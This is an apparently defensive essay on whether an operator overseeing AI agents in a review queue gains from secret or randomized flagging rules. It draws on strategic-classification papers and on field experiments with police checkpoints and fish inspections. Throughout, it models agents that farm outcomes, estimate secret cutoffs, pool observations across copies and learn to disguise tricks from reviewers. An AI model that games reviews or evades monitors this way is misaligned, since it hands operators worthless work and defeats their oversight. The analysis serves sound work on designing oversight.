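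In one example, test scores run from 0 to 2, people are qualified from 1.9 upward, and anyone will raise their score by up to 1 point to pass. The strictest possible published cutoff, 2, lets in everyone who starts above 1, so the test misjudges 45% of people. A cutoff of 2.9 would keep out the unqualified, but nobody can score that high. Now suppose the cutoff is 2, but people think it is 1.8 with a probability of 90% and 2 with a probability of 10%. Going from 1.8 to 2 adds only 10 percentage points to their perceived chance of passing, so people will raise their score to 2 only if they start less than 0.1 below it. Only qualified people start that close, so they pass, everyone else fails, and the test makes no mistakes.

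People in this example had already ruled out every other cutoff, so the best announcement gives them no new information. In the queue, a partial announcement can work better than either silence or full disclosure. Suppose a customer contract fixes the cutoff at 70, and agents think every figure between 50 and 90 is equally likely.

| What the operator announces | How agents respond | Errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
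| The cutoff is 70 | Outcomes between 70 and 90 drop to 70 | 500 farmed outcomes escape |
| Nothing | Nobody tones anything down | 500 honest outcomes go to review |
| The cutoff is between 60 and 75 | Honest outcomes above 60 drop to 60, farmed ones stay put | None |

If the operator announces nothing, each point of toning down raises the chance of escape by 1/40 but uses up 1/20 of the value of escape, so agents don't tone down. Once they know the cutoff is between 60 and 75, each point within that range adds 1/15 to the chance of escape, and any agent that tones down goes all the way to 60. This is worthwhile only for agents that start below 80, so only honest agents do it. The announcement follows from a formula that Cohen and colleagues derive for agents who consider every cutoff in a range equally likely.

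This makes every verdict correct but wastes effort, because an agent with an honest outcome at 65 tones it down to 60 to be safe, even though 65 would have passed. Cohen and colleagues count only accuracy, whereas Braverman and Garg also count the effort of people who deserve to pass. An operator free to publish a cutoff of 60 would also make no errors, so partial disclosure is most useful where something prevents the operator from choosing the right cutoff.

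Cohen and colleagues also find that, for cutoffs at least as strict as the correct one, complete silence never lets more unqualified people through than full disclosure does, and full disclosure never fails more qualified people than any other announcement. An operator that fears missed farming more than wasted reviews therefore has a better case for secrecy than a lender that wants to treat creditworthy applicants fairly. However, this result covers only who ends up on the wrong side of the cutoff, and doesn't account for honest outcomes in the queue crowding out farmed ones.

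Cohen and colleagues are more favourable to secrecy than Ghalme and colleagues, mainly because they assume a learner that knows what agents believe and can plan around it. Even then, finding the best announcement is NP-hard for arbitrary beliefs, so no known method is fast in every case. Agents must also keep their beliefs despite contrary experience. In the test example, people must go on thinking that a score of 1.8 will probably pass, although everyone who gets 1.8 fails.

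*Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) also lets the operator choose what to disclose about its rule. Regulation requires it to disclose part of the rule but not all, so it chooses the rule jointly with a set of possible rules to announce. The two choices are linked because the announcement affects how people respond, and the best rule depends on that response.

### When the rule changes

If the operator changes a secret rule, agents' estimates of it go out of date. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) calculate how many mistakes a decision-maker makes when agents' estimates always lag in this way. Agents arrive one at a time and can't see the current rule. They respond to a weighted average of earlier rules, with weights 1, γ, γ² and so on, starting from the most recent.

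The number γ, between 0 and 1, measures how slowly agents forget. When γ is near 0, agents consider only the latest rule, like students who assume this year's admission cutoff will match last year's. When it is near 1, they weigh all past rules almost equally. The weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9, so agents with that value behave roughly as if they remembered ten rounds.

Suppose agents in the queue have long known that the cutoff is 70. They have lowered the scores of farmed outcomes from between 80 and 90 to 70, and those of honest outcomes from between 70 and 80 to 70. The operator then secretly lowers the cutoff to 60 overnight. The next day, the new cutoff catches the 500 farmed outcomes whose scores had been lowered. It also flags 1,000 honest outcomes, of which 500 had been lowered to 70 and 500 had always scored between 60 and 70.

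If γ is 0.9 and agents learn each day's cutoff afterwards, the weight they give the old cutoff shrinks by 10% a day. Moving from 70 to 60 uses up half the value of escaping a flag, so agents move once that weight falls below one half, after seven days. The operator still flags about 530 honest outcomes on the seventh day, but none on the eighth. If it had announced the change, honest agents would have moved to 60 at once, and farmed outcomes above 80 would still have been too far away to escape. The lasting gain comes from the better cutoff, and secrecy adds a week of false alarms.

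Disguise takes effort in this example, whereas agents in Shao and colleagues' model move without effort among the positions they can reach, but the same delay appears. In one of their cases, an agent can move left or right, and the decision-maker has so far accepted those on the left. A mistake then shows that it should accept those on the right. If the decision-maker announces the new rule, it makes no more mistakes. If it doesn't, agents keep going left for about 1/(1 − γ) rounds, and it keeps misjudging them.

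Hidden rules also make it harder for the decision-maker to learn from its mistakes. An agent that knows it will fail wherever it moves stays put, so the decision-maker sees its true features. If the agent has to estimate the rule and is slightly off, it may move anyway, perhaps to a position that many other agents could have reached. Shao and colleagues write *k*<sub>in</sub> for the largest number of starting points from which agents can reach the same position. If five kinds of work can end up looking identical, *k*<sub>in</sub> is 5, and the decision-maker can't tell which of the five it has misjudged.

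With published rules, the best learner that doesn't randomize makes on the order of *k*<sub>out</sub> · *d* mistakes in the worst case. Here *k*<sub>out</sub> is the largest number of positions an agent can reach, and *d* measures how complicated the candidate rules are. With hidden rules, Shao and colleagues' method keeps the number of mistakes to about

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\cdot k_{\text{in}}\cdot k_{\text{out}}\cdot d,$$

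apart from a logarithmic factor. With γ at 0.9 and *k*<sub>in</sub> at 5, that is 50 times as many. They prove that the factor 1/(1 − γ) is unavoidable in some settings and *k*<sub>in</sub> in others, but not that the two must multiply. If there are only a few candidate rules, a cautious learner can keep its mistakes to roughly the number of candidates. It does this by accepting everyone whom any remaining candidate would accept.

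Shao and colleagues' method for the general case changes the rule as rarely as it can, keeping each rule until it has made a set number of mistakes (12 when γ is 0.9) so that agents have time to update their estimates. An operator who wanted agents to be unsure of the rule would do the opposite. In the paper's hardest cases, agents that deserve to pass must first move to the right place, so the decision-maker wants them to know where it is. If honest work passes without any disguise, the agents with out-of-date estimates are mostly farmers, and the delay helps the operator.

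Shao and colleagues also assume that some rule would judge everyone correctly once agents had adapted to it, and they leave learners that randomize for future work. Agents that use either of two standard learning methods keep trying the option that looks second best from time to time, and the decision-maker's mistakes can then grow without limit even if it has only two candidate rules.

Frequent changes may also give less protection than they seem to. Suppose the cutoff is 60 on half of the days and 70 on the other half. Agents that weigh all past days equally will see a coin toss between the two, so the rule works much like a randomized one with public odds, as long as agents can't predict which days are which. If the operator alternates on a regular schedule, agents can wait for the days when the cutoff is 70.

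### The economics of hidden criteria

Economists view opacity more favourably, partly because they mean something different by it. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) traces the idea to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that civil service candidates would study a whole subject if they couldn't know which part the examiners would choose. In a review queue, the equivalent is a randomized rule, which needn't be secret.

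Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compares exams to police patrols that try to stop drivers from speeding. Drivers who know where the police are slow down only there. Keeping the locations secret may make them slow down everywhere, but only if the risk of a fine is high enough. Lazear concludes that schools should tell pupils who find learning hard exactly what the test requires, because a small chance that any given topic will come up won't persuade them to study it. A vaguer test works better for pupils who learn more easily.

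The same reasoning applies to an operator that has only 50 reviews for its 1,000 suspicious outcomes. In the original lottery example, deterring large tricks takes a review rate above 10%. If the operator spreads the 50 reviews evenly, the rate is 5%, and agents farm all 1,000 outcomes because they gain an average of 2 points by farming. If 450 of the outcomes involve payment software and the operator announces that it will review only those, the rate for that group rises to about 11%. That deters farming there, but agents still farm the other 550. With 101 reviews, the operator could deter farming across all 1,000 outcomes and would have no reason to single out a group.

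Ederer and colleagues study a worker who has two tasks and knows which one he finds easier, though his employer doesn't. The employer wants both done and pays in proportion to measured performance on each. They prove that no set of published pay rates, even with a choice of contracts, will get both kinds of worker to put effort into both tasks. The employer can do this by tossing a coin to decide which task earns the higher rate. If the worker dislikes risk and learns the result only after working, he will put some effort into both tasks as insurance.

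How much he insures himself depends heavily on his risk aversion. Suppose the pay rate is 1, each unit of effort on the harder task is 20% more burdensome, and only the task chosen by the coin toss earns anything. By Ederer and colleagues' formulas, a worker whose risk aversion is 4 puts 0.23 units of effort into the easier task and 0.19 into the harder one. At a risk aversion of 1, he puts in 0.31 and 0.12. Below about 0.4, he does only the easier task despite the coin toss.

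The employer has to compensate the worker for the risk, so the coin toss isn't always worthwhile. Published rates do better if the employer knows which task the worker prefers, or if the worker's preference is stronger than the employer's need for balance. The coin toss does better if the worker has only a slight preference and the employer has a strong enough need for both tasks to be done. It also has an advantage if the worker is very averse to risk and the employer can measure performance precisely.

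Lazear finds benefits from opacity even when the school knows its pupils, while Ederer and colleagues find none unless the worker has private knowledge. Ederer and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the fact that Lazear's test can cover only a limited number of topics, while the employer in their model can measure and reward every task. A queue that reviews 200 of 10,000 outcomes is closer to Lazear's test.

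One advantage of the coin toss over the review lottery is that it doesn't depend on a promise. Ederer and colleagues consider an employer that waits for the results and then chooses which task to pay more for. To save money, it will choose the task on which the worker did less, which gives the worker even more reason to balance his effort. By contrast, an operator that reconsiders its lottery after agents have behaved well has an incentive to stop reviewing.

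The coin toss may work less well on AI agents, however, because it relies on risk aversion, and training that rewards a high average score gives an agent little reason to hedge. A review lottery can still deter such an agent by lowering the average payoff from gaming. Ederer and colleagues also limit their analysis to pay that rises in proportion to performance. They acknowledge that a complicated published contract could give workers the same incentives as the coin toss at a lower cost to the employer, but they think people would find it hard to understand, though language models might find it easier.

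## What agents can learn from the outcomes they observe

A secret cutoff confuses agents only until they work out where it is. How long that takes depends on how much they learn from each result, which the operator can estimate in advance and partly control.

### Seven results or 225

Suppose suspicion scores run from 0 to 1 and the operator flags everything above a fixed, secret cutoff. Each result an agent sees, whether a pass or a flag, can rule out part of the range where the cutoff might be, and the most informative results rule out half of the remaining range. Seven of these leave 1/2⁷ = 1/128 of the scale, so the agent knows the cutoff to within 1% of the scale.

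This is the best case for agents, because it assumes that they know the score of each outcome and that the result depends only on that score. Agents that collect results from ordinary work, with scores spread evenly over the scale, need about 200 results on average to narrow the range to 1% of the scale.

A review rate takes longer to learn, because one result reveals little about a probability. After *n* outcomes, the standard error of an agent's estimate, which is the typical size of its mistake, is

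$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

To estimate a review rate of 10% with a standard error of 2 percentage points, an agent needs to observe 225 outcomes (0.1 × 0.9 / 0.02²). Halving the standard error takes four times as many. For the ordinary class, whose review rate is 1.1%, a standard error of 0.2 points takes about 2,700 outcomes.

The two rules differ more in how much this knowledge helps agents. Agents who know the cutoff can farm just below it, but knowing the review rates of 10.1% and 1.1% doesn't help, because those rates deter even agents who know them. If an operator instead reviews only 5% of suspicious outcomes and hopes agents will guess 10%, then after 225 outcomes agents would estimate the rate at about 5%, give or take 1.5 points, and start farming.

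A lottery also depends on keeping the draw secret, and even a partial leak undermines it. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (2015) points out that most patrol models assume attackers know the odds but can't see any part of the day's assignment. If agents could find out, before doing the work, which half of the suspicious outcomes the operator would review, they would exploit the other 450 or so. The paper shows that leaks make a key step in computing the best patrol NP-hard, although the best patrol is easy to compute without them.

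### Many copies with one memory

An agent that submits five outcomes a day needs 45 days to see 225 results, but a hundred copies of it that share a memory need less than half a day. The operator therefore has to count results across all connected agents, however few each one sees. If all the agents in the queue pooled their results, they would have 1,000 suspicious outcomes a day, enough to estimate that review rate with a standard error of about 1 point. They could locate a secret cutoff much sooner. If the operator changes the cutoff every week, the relevant count is the whole group's results for that week.

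People also pool their results. Ghalme and colleagues mention a German campaign against the secrecy of the credit-scoring system SCHUFA, in which members of the public donated their data so that organizers could try to reconstruct the algorithm.

### Attackers with only a few observations

Real attackers may watch a patrol for only a few days before they strike. In *Security Games with Limited Surveillance*, An, Kempe and colleagues model an attacker who starts with a belief about the patrol schedule, updates it after each observation, and then strikes the target that looks best. In this model, the defender knows the attacker's initial belief and the number of observations.

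More observations don't always help the attacker. In one example, a single guard protects one of two targets, worth 1 and 0.99, and the defender loses a target's value if the attacker strikes it while it is unguarded. An attacker who has watched once strikes the target that had no guard that day, and the defender's average loss is 0.497 at best. An attacker who has watched twice and seen the guard once at each target strikes the more valuable one. The defender can exploit this by guarding that target about 61% of the time, which cuts the average loss to 0.469.

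An and colleagues also simulated random games with five targets and payoffs between −100 and 100. When the attacker had made one observation, a defender who planned for a fully informed attacker did 49.3 points worse than one who planned for the single observation. After ten observations, the difference was 26.2 points. However, the simulated attackers were slow to learn. In the standard setup, they initially believed that the defender guarded all targets equally and gave this belief as much weight as 55 observations. The defender knew that ten real observations would hardly change this belief.

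A defender who isn't sure how many observations the attacker has made should guess high. In these simulations, the defender lost 41 points by planning for one observation when the attacker had made ten, compared with 21.3 points by planning for ten when the attacker had made one.

Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2014), in *Lazy Defenders Are Almost Optimal Against Diligent Attackers*, argue that defenders often needn't guess at all. They study zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. An attacker who is wrong about the odds can't choose a better target than one who knows them, so in these games the defender never suffers from the attacker's ignorance. The defender could still do better by planning around that ignorance, but the possible improvement shrinks as the attacker learns. For one guard who covers one target at a time, with payoffs between −1 and 1, their proof limits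 it to

$$2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(k+1)}{k}}+\frac{2}{k+1}$$

after *k* observations. That is about 0.32 for 225 observations and 0.06 for 10,000, which a large group of agents could collect in a day.

A review queue is not a zero-sum game, though. When a reviewer catches a farmed outcome, the agent loses 36 points, but the operator doesn't gain 36 and still has a worthless piece of work. Blum and colleagues show that their result can fail badly in games that aren't zero-sum, even after many observations. An agent that underestimates the review rate will farm outcomes, and both it and the operator will lose.

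*Security Games with Surveillance Cost and Optimal Timing of Attack Execution* (An, Brown and colleagues) models an attacker who loses points for each observation and can stop at any time. Each new observation changes the attacker's belief less than the one before, so at some point another isn't worth the lost points. If the difference between success and capture is 40 points and each observation loses the attacker 0.4, the attacker makes fewer than 100. Agents in a queue can learn the review rate without losing points while doing honest work. But to learn whether reviewers recognize a particular trick, an agent has to submit the trick and risk 36 points.

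### Reviews that agents never see

At a review rate of 10%, an agent that observes 20 outcomes has a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of seeing no reviews. At a review rate of 1.1%, the chance is 80%. An agent that relies only on its own experience may conclude that nobody is checking.

If the agent then starts exploiting the ordinary class, it will get away with about 90 small tricks on average before a reviewer catches one. Those tricks gain it 36 points and getting caught loses it 36, so it ends up roughly where it started. The operator, however, has received 90 worthless outcomes.

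Larger penalties don't solve this problem. If the operator raised the loss from 36 points to 360, a review rate just above 0.11% would in theory deter small tricks, but about 98% of agents would then see no reviews in their first 20 outcomes. For rule-breaking by people, Teodorescu, Plonsky and colleagues (2021) reach the conclusion stated in their paper's title, *Frequency of enforcement is more important than the severity of punishment*.

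An operator whose rates are high enough to deter informed agents should therefore announce them, because agents would otherwise need hundreds of results to learn them. Psychologists have also found that people tend to give rare events too little weight when they learn about them from experience, and too much when they read a description of the odds.

*Super-underweighting of rare events with repeated descriptive summaries* (2016) cites field studies which suggest that summaries of how common a rare danger is can make people take more risks. The operator would probably do better to state the 1.1% rate than to send each agent a daily report on its reviews, which would show no reviews about four days out of five for an agent that submits 20 ordinary outcomes a day. Agents that check the rate against their own experience also need to hear about every review, including those that find nothing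 wrong. Otherwise honest agents will never know that anyone has reviewed their work.

Agents that pool their observations are less likely to underestimate the risk from a lottery, which helps the operator. A hundred agents with 20 ordinary outcomes each have 2,000 results between them, and the chance that none went to review is practically zero. But pooling also makes a secret cutoff easier to evade.

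### When testing the system discourages an attacker

Agents that test a secret rule may get a discouraging result and give up. *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?* (Martonosi and Barnett, 2006) studies this possibility with a model of US airport security, where software selects some passengers for a more thorough search.

In their example, a lone terrorist has a 60% chance of being someone the software considers high risk. High-risk passengers get the thorough search, which stops him 85% of the time. Everyone else gets a basic search, which stops him 20% of the time. He will attack only if his chance of success is at least 25%.

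If he doesn't test the system, his chance of success is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.8, or 41%, so he attacks. He can instead take a flight without a weapon first to see which search he gets. If he gets the thorough one, he gives up, because an attack would have only a 15% chance of success. If he gets the basic one, he attacks with an 80% chance of success. The overall chance of a successful attack is then 0.4 × 0.8, or 32%.

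This result depends on how much risk the terrorist will accept. If he will accept a 15% chance of success, he attacks whatever he learns, and the figure stays at 41%. If he requires 50%, he won't attack without testing the system first, so testing raises the chance of a successful attack from zero to 32%. The model also assumes that his risk rating stays the same between flights. If it changed, he would learn less from the test.

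It matters even more that the attacker is alone. Martonosi and Barnett were responding to Chakrabarti and Strauss, who argued in 2002 that a terrorist group can keep sending members on test flights until the software clears one. If the software rates each member independently, there is a 64% chance that it clears at least one member of a group of two. The chance of a successful attack is then 51%, higher than without testing. It rises to 63% with three members and approaches 80% with a very large group. Martonosi and Barnett doubt that terrorist groups are that large, or that intelligence services would miss the links between members.

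AI agents are easy to copy. Copies that submit the same work would not count as independent attempts, but an agent can try many different tricks. If the operator uses a fixed secret rule, one trick that passes may work for every agent that shares a memory of it. If the operator picks work to flag at random, agents can learn little from a pass about whether the next attempt will succeed.

Test runs can also expose weak reviewers. The September 11 hijackers made trial flights, and screening software flagged six of the 19 on the day of the attacks. According to Martonosi and Barnett, the hijackers already knew that the extra search for flagged passengers was no threat to their plans, so better selection would not have helped. In their model, improving the basic search that everyone goes through reduces successful attacks more than an equal improvement in either the selection or the extra search.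 The equivalent for an operator is to strengthen the automatic checks that every outcome goes through.

### Giving out less information

Statisticians have a similar problem with holdout data, which they set aside to check their conclusions. If they check too often, they fit their conclusions to chance patterns in that data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates this with random data in which no classifier can be right more than 50% of the time. A simulated analyst uses the holdout data to help choose 500 variables and then again to test the resulting classifier, which scores over 63%.

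Their solution is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which controls the analyst's access to the holdout data. The analyst submits a result from the training data, and the algorithm compares it with the corresponding holdout figure. If the two roughly agree, the algorithm only confirms that they do. If they don't, it returns the holdout figure with random noise added and subtracts one from a fixed budget. Once the budget runs out, it stops answering. In the same simulation, Thresholdout gave a valid estimate of the classifier's accuracy.

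One way to analyse such limits is to count the histories of answers an analyst could see. With *k* yes-or-no answers, there are at most 2ᵏ histories. If any analysis fixed in advance has probability β of giving a misleading result, an analysis chosen after seeing those answers has probability at most 2ᵏβ of doing so.

An operator can limit what an agent learns by reducing the number of result histories it could see. An agent that sees 200 pass-or-flag results could see any of 2²⁰⁰ histories, or 200 bits of information. If the operator stops reporting results after the second flag, only 20,101 histories are possible, or about 14 bits. That is a large reduction, but locating a cutoff to within 1% takes less than 7 bits. Feedback limits work better for holdout data because it can contain much more information, such as 10,000 bits in 10,000 yes-or-no labels. A flagging rule based on many features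 would also be harder to reconstruct than a single cutoff, but an agent doesn't need to know the whole rule if it already has one trick that passes.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) presents an algorithm that limits feedback in machine-learning competitions. Contestants on sites such as Kaggle submit predictions, and a public leaderboard shows how accurate they are on hidden labels. Contestants can raise their scores by submitting repeatedly, without improving their models. The Ladder algorithm shows a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a clear margin. The error in an ordinary leaderboard's scores can grow with the square root of the number of submissions, while the limit on the Ladder's error grows more slowly than the logarithm of that number.

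Blum and Hardt reran a real Kaggle competition with 1,785 usable submissions from 200 teams. The Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle, and the differences were not statistically significant. Blum and Hardt used a version that sets the margin automatically. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015) later showed that contestants could exploit this version. Versions with a fixed margin are harder to exploit.

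All of this assumes contestants can't get around the limit by opening more accounts. Zheng proves an upper bound on the error that grows with the cube root of the number of accounts, so the bound doubles when a contestant has eight times as many. A contestant who opens a new account for every submission gets as much information as from an ordinary leaderboard. Blum and Hardt describe a version that keeps one record for each place on the leaderboard instead of one for each team, so it doesn't depend on who owns which account. An operator could likewise set one limit for all of a customer's agents.

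The operator can also add noise to the results or delay them. If the operator gave agents the wrong result 10% of the time, each result would carry about half a bit, and agents would need at least 13 results instead of seven to locate the cutoff to within 1%. If 40% of results were wrong, they would need at least 229, but honest agents would also learn almost nothing from their results. Delay can make the information useless without reducing its total amount. If the operator replaces the cutoff every week with one that agents can't predict, and reports results after eight days, agents learn only about cutoffs that no longer apply.

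### What honest agents lose

An honest agent can use feedback to find out which of its habits look suspicious. With less feedback, it will keep submitting work that ends up in the queue, which adds to the price of opacity. The methods for data analysis have similar drawbacks. A contestant who makes a small but real improvement may see no change in score under the Ladder, and an analyst who has used up the Thresholdout budget gets no more answers. If many agents shared such a budget, a few careless or hostile ones could use it up for everyone.

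Less feedback can also weaken deterrence, because the loss of 36 points is itself an outcome that agents learn from. If the operator reports only a monthly total, or waits weeks before subtracting the points, training may fail to connect the loss with the trick that caused it. That would make it harder for the agent to learn where the cutoff is, but also harder to learn that farming isn't worthwhile.

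If the lottery's rates are high enough, the operator can avoid most of these losses. It can publish the rates, report each review as soon as it ends and tell agents what was wrong with their work, because none of this helps them predict the next draw. It might still withhold some details of how reviewers recognize farming, since agents could use those to design tricks that reviewers miss.

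## Experiments with uncertain and changing enforcement

The agents in these calculations learn as fast as is mathematically possible. People are slower and less consistent, so researchers have to measure how they respond to unpredictable enforcement. Two field experiments, on roads in India and at fish markets in Chile, randomly assigned places to predictable or unpredictable inspections and measured offences without relying on what inspectors caught. Laboratory tax games have instead tested whether people cheat less when they don't know their chance of an audit.

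### Drunk drivers in Rajasthan

*The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) describes a crackdown on drunk driving in the Indian state of Rajasthan, where the police had almost never tested drivers for alcohol. It ran in the autumns of 2010 and 2011 and involved 223 police stations. For each station, the police ranked the three best places to catch drunk drivers. The researchers assigned 75 stations to hold all their checkpoints at the best place and 72 to move among the three places on random days. The other 76 carried on as before. The checkpoints ran from 7 to 10 p.m. for one to three months. Police impounded the vehicles of drunk drivers, who usually also paid a fine of 2,000 rupees.

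The main outcome was the number of night-time road accidents anywhere in a station's territory, so a drunk driver who avoided the checkpoint and crashed on another road still counted. A typical station had about one such accident a month. During the crackdown and the 90 days after it, night accidents fell by 35% at stations with rotating checkpoints. At stations with fixed checkpoints the estimated fall was 8%, which could easily be chance. If the two strategies worked equally well, a gap this large would turn up in only about one trial in 77. Night deaths fell by 36% with rotation, but deaths are rare enough that the data can't separate this from the result at fixed stations. (The paper's abstract credits rotation with falls of 17% and 25%. According to its main text, those are averages over both kinds of station.)

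Accidents barely fell with fixed checkpoints, but police at those stations caught about 0.1 fewer drunk drivers per checkpoint with each passing week, against an average of 1.3. At rotating stations, the number caught hardly changed. A police chief who saw only the number of drivers caught might have wrongly concluded that the fixed checkpoints were reducing drunk driving.

It is less clear where the drivers went. After the crackdown, 109 stations held one last checkpoint at the second-best place. Rotating stations caught 63% fewer drunk drivers there than stations that had taken no part in the crackdown. Fixed stations caught about 32% fewer, although they had never checked that road before, so drivers had apparently not moved there in large numbers. To explain this, Banerjee and colleagues fitted a model in which drivers try out roads and update their beliefs about each one. In the model,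 drivers who meet the police on the first road infer that a crackdown is under way. They think the second road is risky too, but they expect few checks on the third, try it, and keep using it if they meet no police. The last checkpoint covered only the second road, so the move to the third is inferred from the model.

### Illegal fish in Chile

Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake every September, when the fish reproduce. For *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) worked with the national fisheries agency to vary how inspectors enforced the ban in 2015. Fish vendors travel together around a circuit of street markets, setting up in each on fixed days of the week. The researchers randomly assigned 83 of 106 circuits to inspections. Inspectors visited some of these on a regular schedule and others on days that changed from week to week. Separately, the researchers set the frequency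 at one or two visits a week. Inspectors who found hake confiscated it and fined the vendor $200, about two weeks' earnings.

To check whether vendors were selling hake, the researchers sent 29 people posing as customers, who tried to buy it on about 900 visits to stalls during the month. The table shows the change in the share of stalls that would sell hake, compared with circuits that had neither inspections nor an information campaign for shoppers. Each inspected circuit counts once under schedule and once under frequency.

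| Inspections | Circuits | Change in stalls selling hake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predictable days | 39 | −6 points |
| Unpredictable days | 44 | −19 points |
| Once a week | 49 | −16 points |
| Twice a week | 34 | −7 points |

The difference between predictable and unpredictable days is statistically significant, and the effect of predictable visits is not distinguishable from zero. These changes are in addition to a 36-point fall in the comparison circuits, where vendors also sold less hake as the month went on.

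The shoppers saw vendors adapt in two ways. Some kept hake out of sight, often in a cooler behind the price board, and sold it to customers who asked. Others put fresh hake on ice and told inspectors it was from August, before the ban. Inspectors tended to accept this, even though the ban also covered frozen hake. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake on inspected circuits did one or the other. After a fourth visit, almost all did. The inspectors found illegal hake at 11% of the stalls they checked, about a third of the rate the shoppers found.

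Inspections cut sales of fresh hake on display by 18 percentage points. With hidden and frozen fish included, the cut was 13 points and no longer statistically significant, so counting only the fresh fish on display would have overstated the effect of inspections. An operator that measured farming by its own flags would overstate the effect of its enforcement in the same way.

### Surprise, coverage and the number of inspections

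Unpredictable enforcement might work simply because it involves more enforcement. The Rajasthan experiment can test this because Banerjee and colleagues also randomly assigned stations to hold one, two or three checkpoints a week. The table shows the estimated change in night accidents.

| Checkpoints a week | Fixed place | Rotating places |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −10% | −30% |
| 2 | −7% | −31% |
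| 3 | −9% | −46% |

On these estimates, one rotating checkpoint a week did more good than three fixed ones. But the groups are small, and only the estimates for two and three rotating checkpoints a week differ reliably from zero. Police also skipped more than a third of the checkpoints that surveyors went to observe, and skipped more when they had three a week to run. They were about equally likely to skip fixed and rotating checkpoints, so the skipping doesn't explain the difference between the fixed and rotating estimates.

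In Chile, according to its records, the agency visited circuits with an unpredictable schedule an average of 2.7 times each and those with a predictable schedule 2.4 times. The extra visits probably explain little of the 13-point difference, since circuits assigned to more frequent inspection did no better.

The effect of surprise is harder to separate from that of coverage. Rotating checkpoints were unpredictable, but they also reached three roads instead of one. In Chile, the unpredictable visits fell on more days of the week and so covered more of each circuit's markets. A published timetable that covered every road or market would have shown how much surprise adds, but neither experiment included one. In a review queue, wider coverage means reviewing ordinary outcomes as well as suspicious ones. The lottery with 101 and 99 reviews provides both surprise and wider coverage, and the experiments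 don't show which matters more.

Some evidence suggests that Chilean vendors moved their sales to markets that inspectors did not visit. On circuits with more than two markets, vendors were about 30 percentage points less likely to sell hake at the never-visited markets than at the others at the start of the month. By the second half of the month, the gap had almost closed. However, the agency chose which markets on a circuit to visit, partly for convenience, so something else about those markets may explain the change. Neither experiment used a Stackelberg game to set its odds, unlike a trial on the Los Angeles Metro.

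### Inspections that teach people how to cheat

The weaker result for frequent inspections in Chile is the strangest finding in either experiment. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak explain it with a model in which each visit teaches vendors two things. They learn that inspectors are likely to come, which deters them, and they learn what inspectors fail to check, which helps them cheat. A vendor who hides the fish expects a payoff of

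$$v-\Omega\,\hat\theta\,\bigl(1-g(Y)\bigr)-c,$$

where *v* is the gain from selling hake, Ω the fine, θ̂ the vendor's estimate of the chance of a visit, and *c* the cost of hiding. The function *g*(*Y*) is the chance that hiding works after *Y* past visits, and it rises with each visit.

In their simulations, the fine is 18 times the average gain from selling, hiding the fish costs a tenth of that gain, and hiding works 70% of the time once vendors have learned to do it well. For a vendor with the average gain, selling openly is profitable until the chance of a visit exceeds 1/18, or 5.6%. Selling with practiced hiding is profitable until the chance exceeds 0.9/(18 × 0.3), or 16.7%, so deterring vendors who have learned the inspectors' habits takes three times as many visits.

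Agents in a review queue could likewise learn from their reviews how to disguise large tricks. If reviewers then recognized only 30% of these tricks, the operator would need 333 reviews a day for suspicious outcomes alone. The operator would do better to vary what reviewers look for, or to use several reviewers with different methods, so that an agent that got past one reviewer might not get past the next.

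The evidence that frequent inspection backfires is thin. A gap as large as the one between 16 and 7 points would arise by chance in more than a quarter of such trials. In Rajasthan, more rotating checkpoints were associated with fewer accidents. The model predicts only a temporary disadvantage. In the simulations, frequent visits deter vendors better at first, then worse for a while as vendors learn to hide fish sooner, then better again once vendors have nothing left to learn. A one-month experiment could easily have caught the middle phase. Cutting reviews because of this result would be a mistake, but the result is a good reason to check whether reviewers still catch what they used to catch.

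Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak also compared inspections with a campaign of letters, flyers and posters asking shoppers not to buy hake in September. The campaign cut sales by 13 percentage points, about as much as inspections did, and vendors who faced the campaign but no inspections didn't hide or freeze any fish. The campaign cost $4.98 for each hake it saved. Unpredictable inspections cost $4.51 and predictable ones $13.11, even though the agency had to keep inspectors on call for the unpredictable visits. The Chilean government chose to expand the campaign, which, unlike inspections, wouldn't need constant revision as vendors adapted.

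### Tax games in the laboratory

In a typical tax experiment, subjects receive or earn some money, report an income to the experimenter and pay tax on the amount they report. The experimenter audits some reports and fines any audited subject who under-reported. Since the experimenter knows everyone's true income, they can measure how much each subject cheated, audited or not.

Alm, Jackson and McKee (1992), in *Institutional Uncertainty and Taxpayer Compliance*, varied whether subjects knew the exact tax rate, fine and chance of an audit. When subjects got nothing in return for their taxes, uncertainty made them report more of their income. When the taxes funded something the whole group shared, uncertainty made them report less. So withholding the odds can reduce compliance among people who have some reason to cooperate. Most agents in a review queue are closer to the first group, but an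 honest agent that benefits from a trustworthy ranking partly resembles the second.

These subjects could never predict whether they would face an audit, even when they knew the odds, so the experiment tests secrecy about the odds, while the field experiments test whether people can predict the time and place of an inspection. Neither field experiment compared published odds with unpublished ones, and Banerjee and colleagues could only simulate an announcement. In their model, police with 20 checkpoints to use over 120 days can cut drunk driving by at most 67% if the crackdown starts without warning, and by 72% if they announce it first. If drivers know the true odds from long experience, the best unannounced crackdown puts 90% of the checkpoints on the most popular road, lasts only 20 days and cuts drunk driving by 97%. The remaining checkpoints keep drivers from learning that the other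 roads are safe. These figures are uncertain because the standard error of the model's estimate of how much drivers dislike meeting the police is nearly as large as the estimate itself, and nobody in Rajasthan had long experience of checkpoints.

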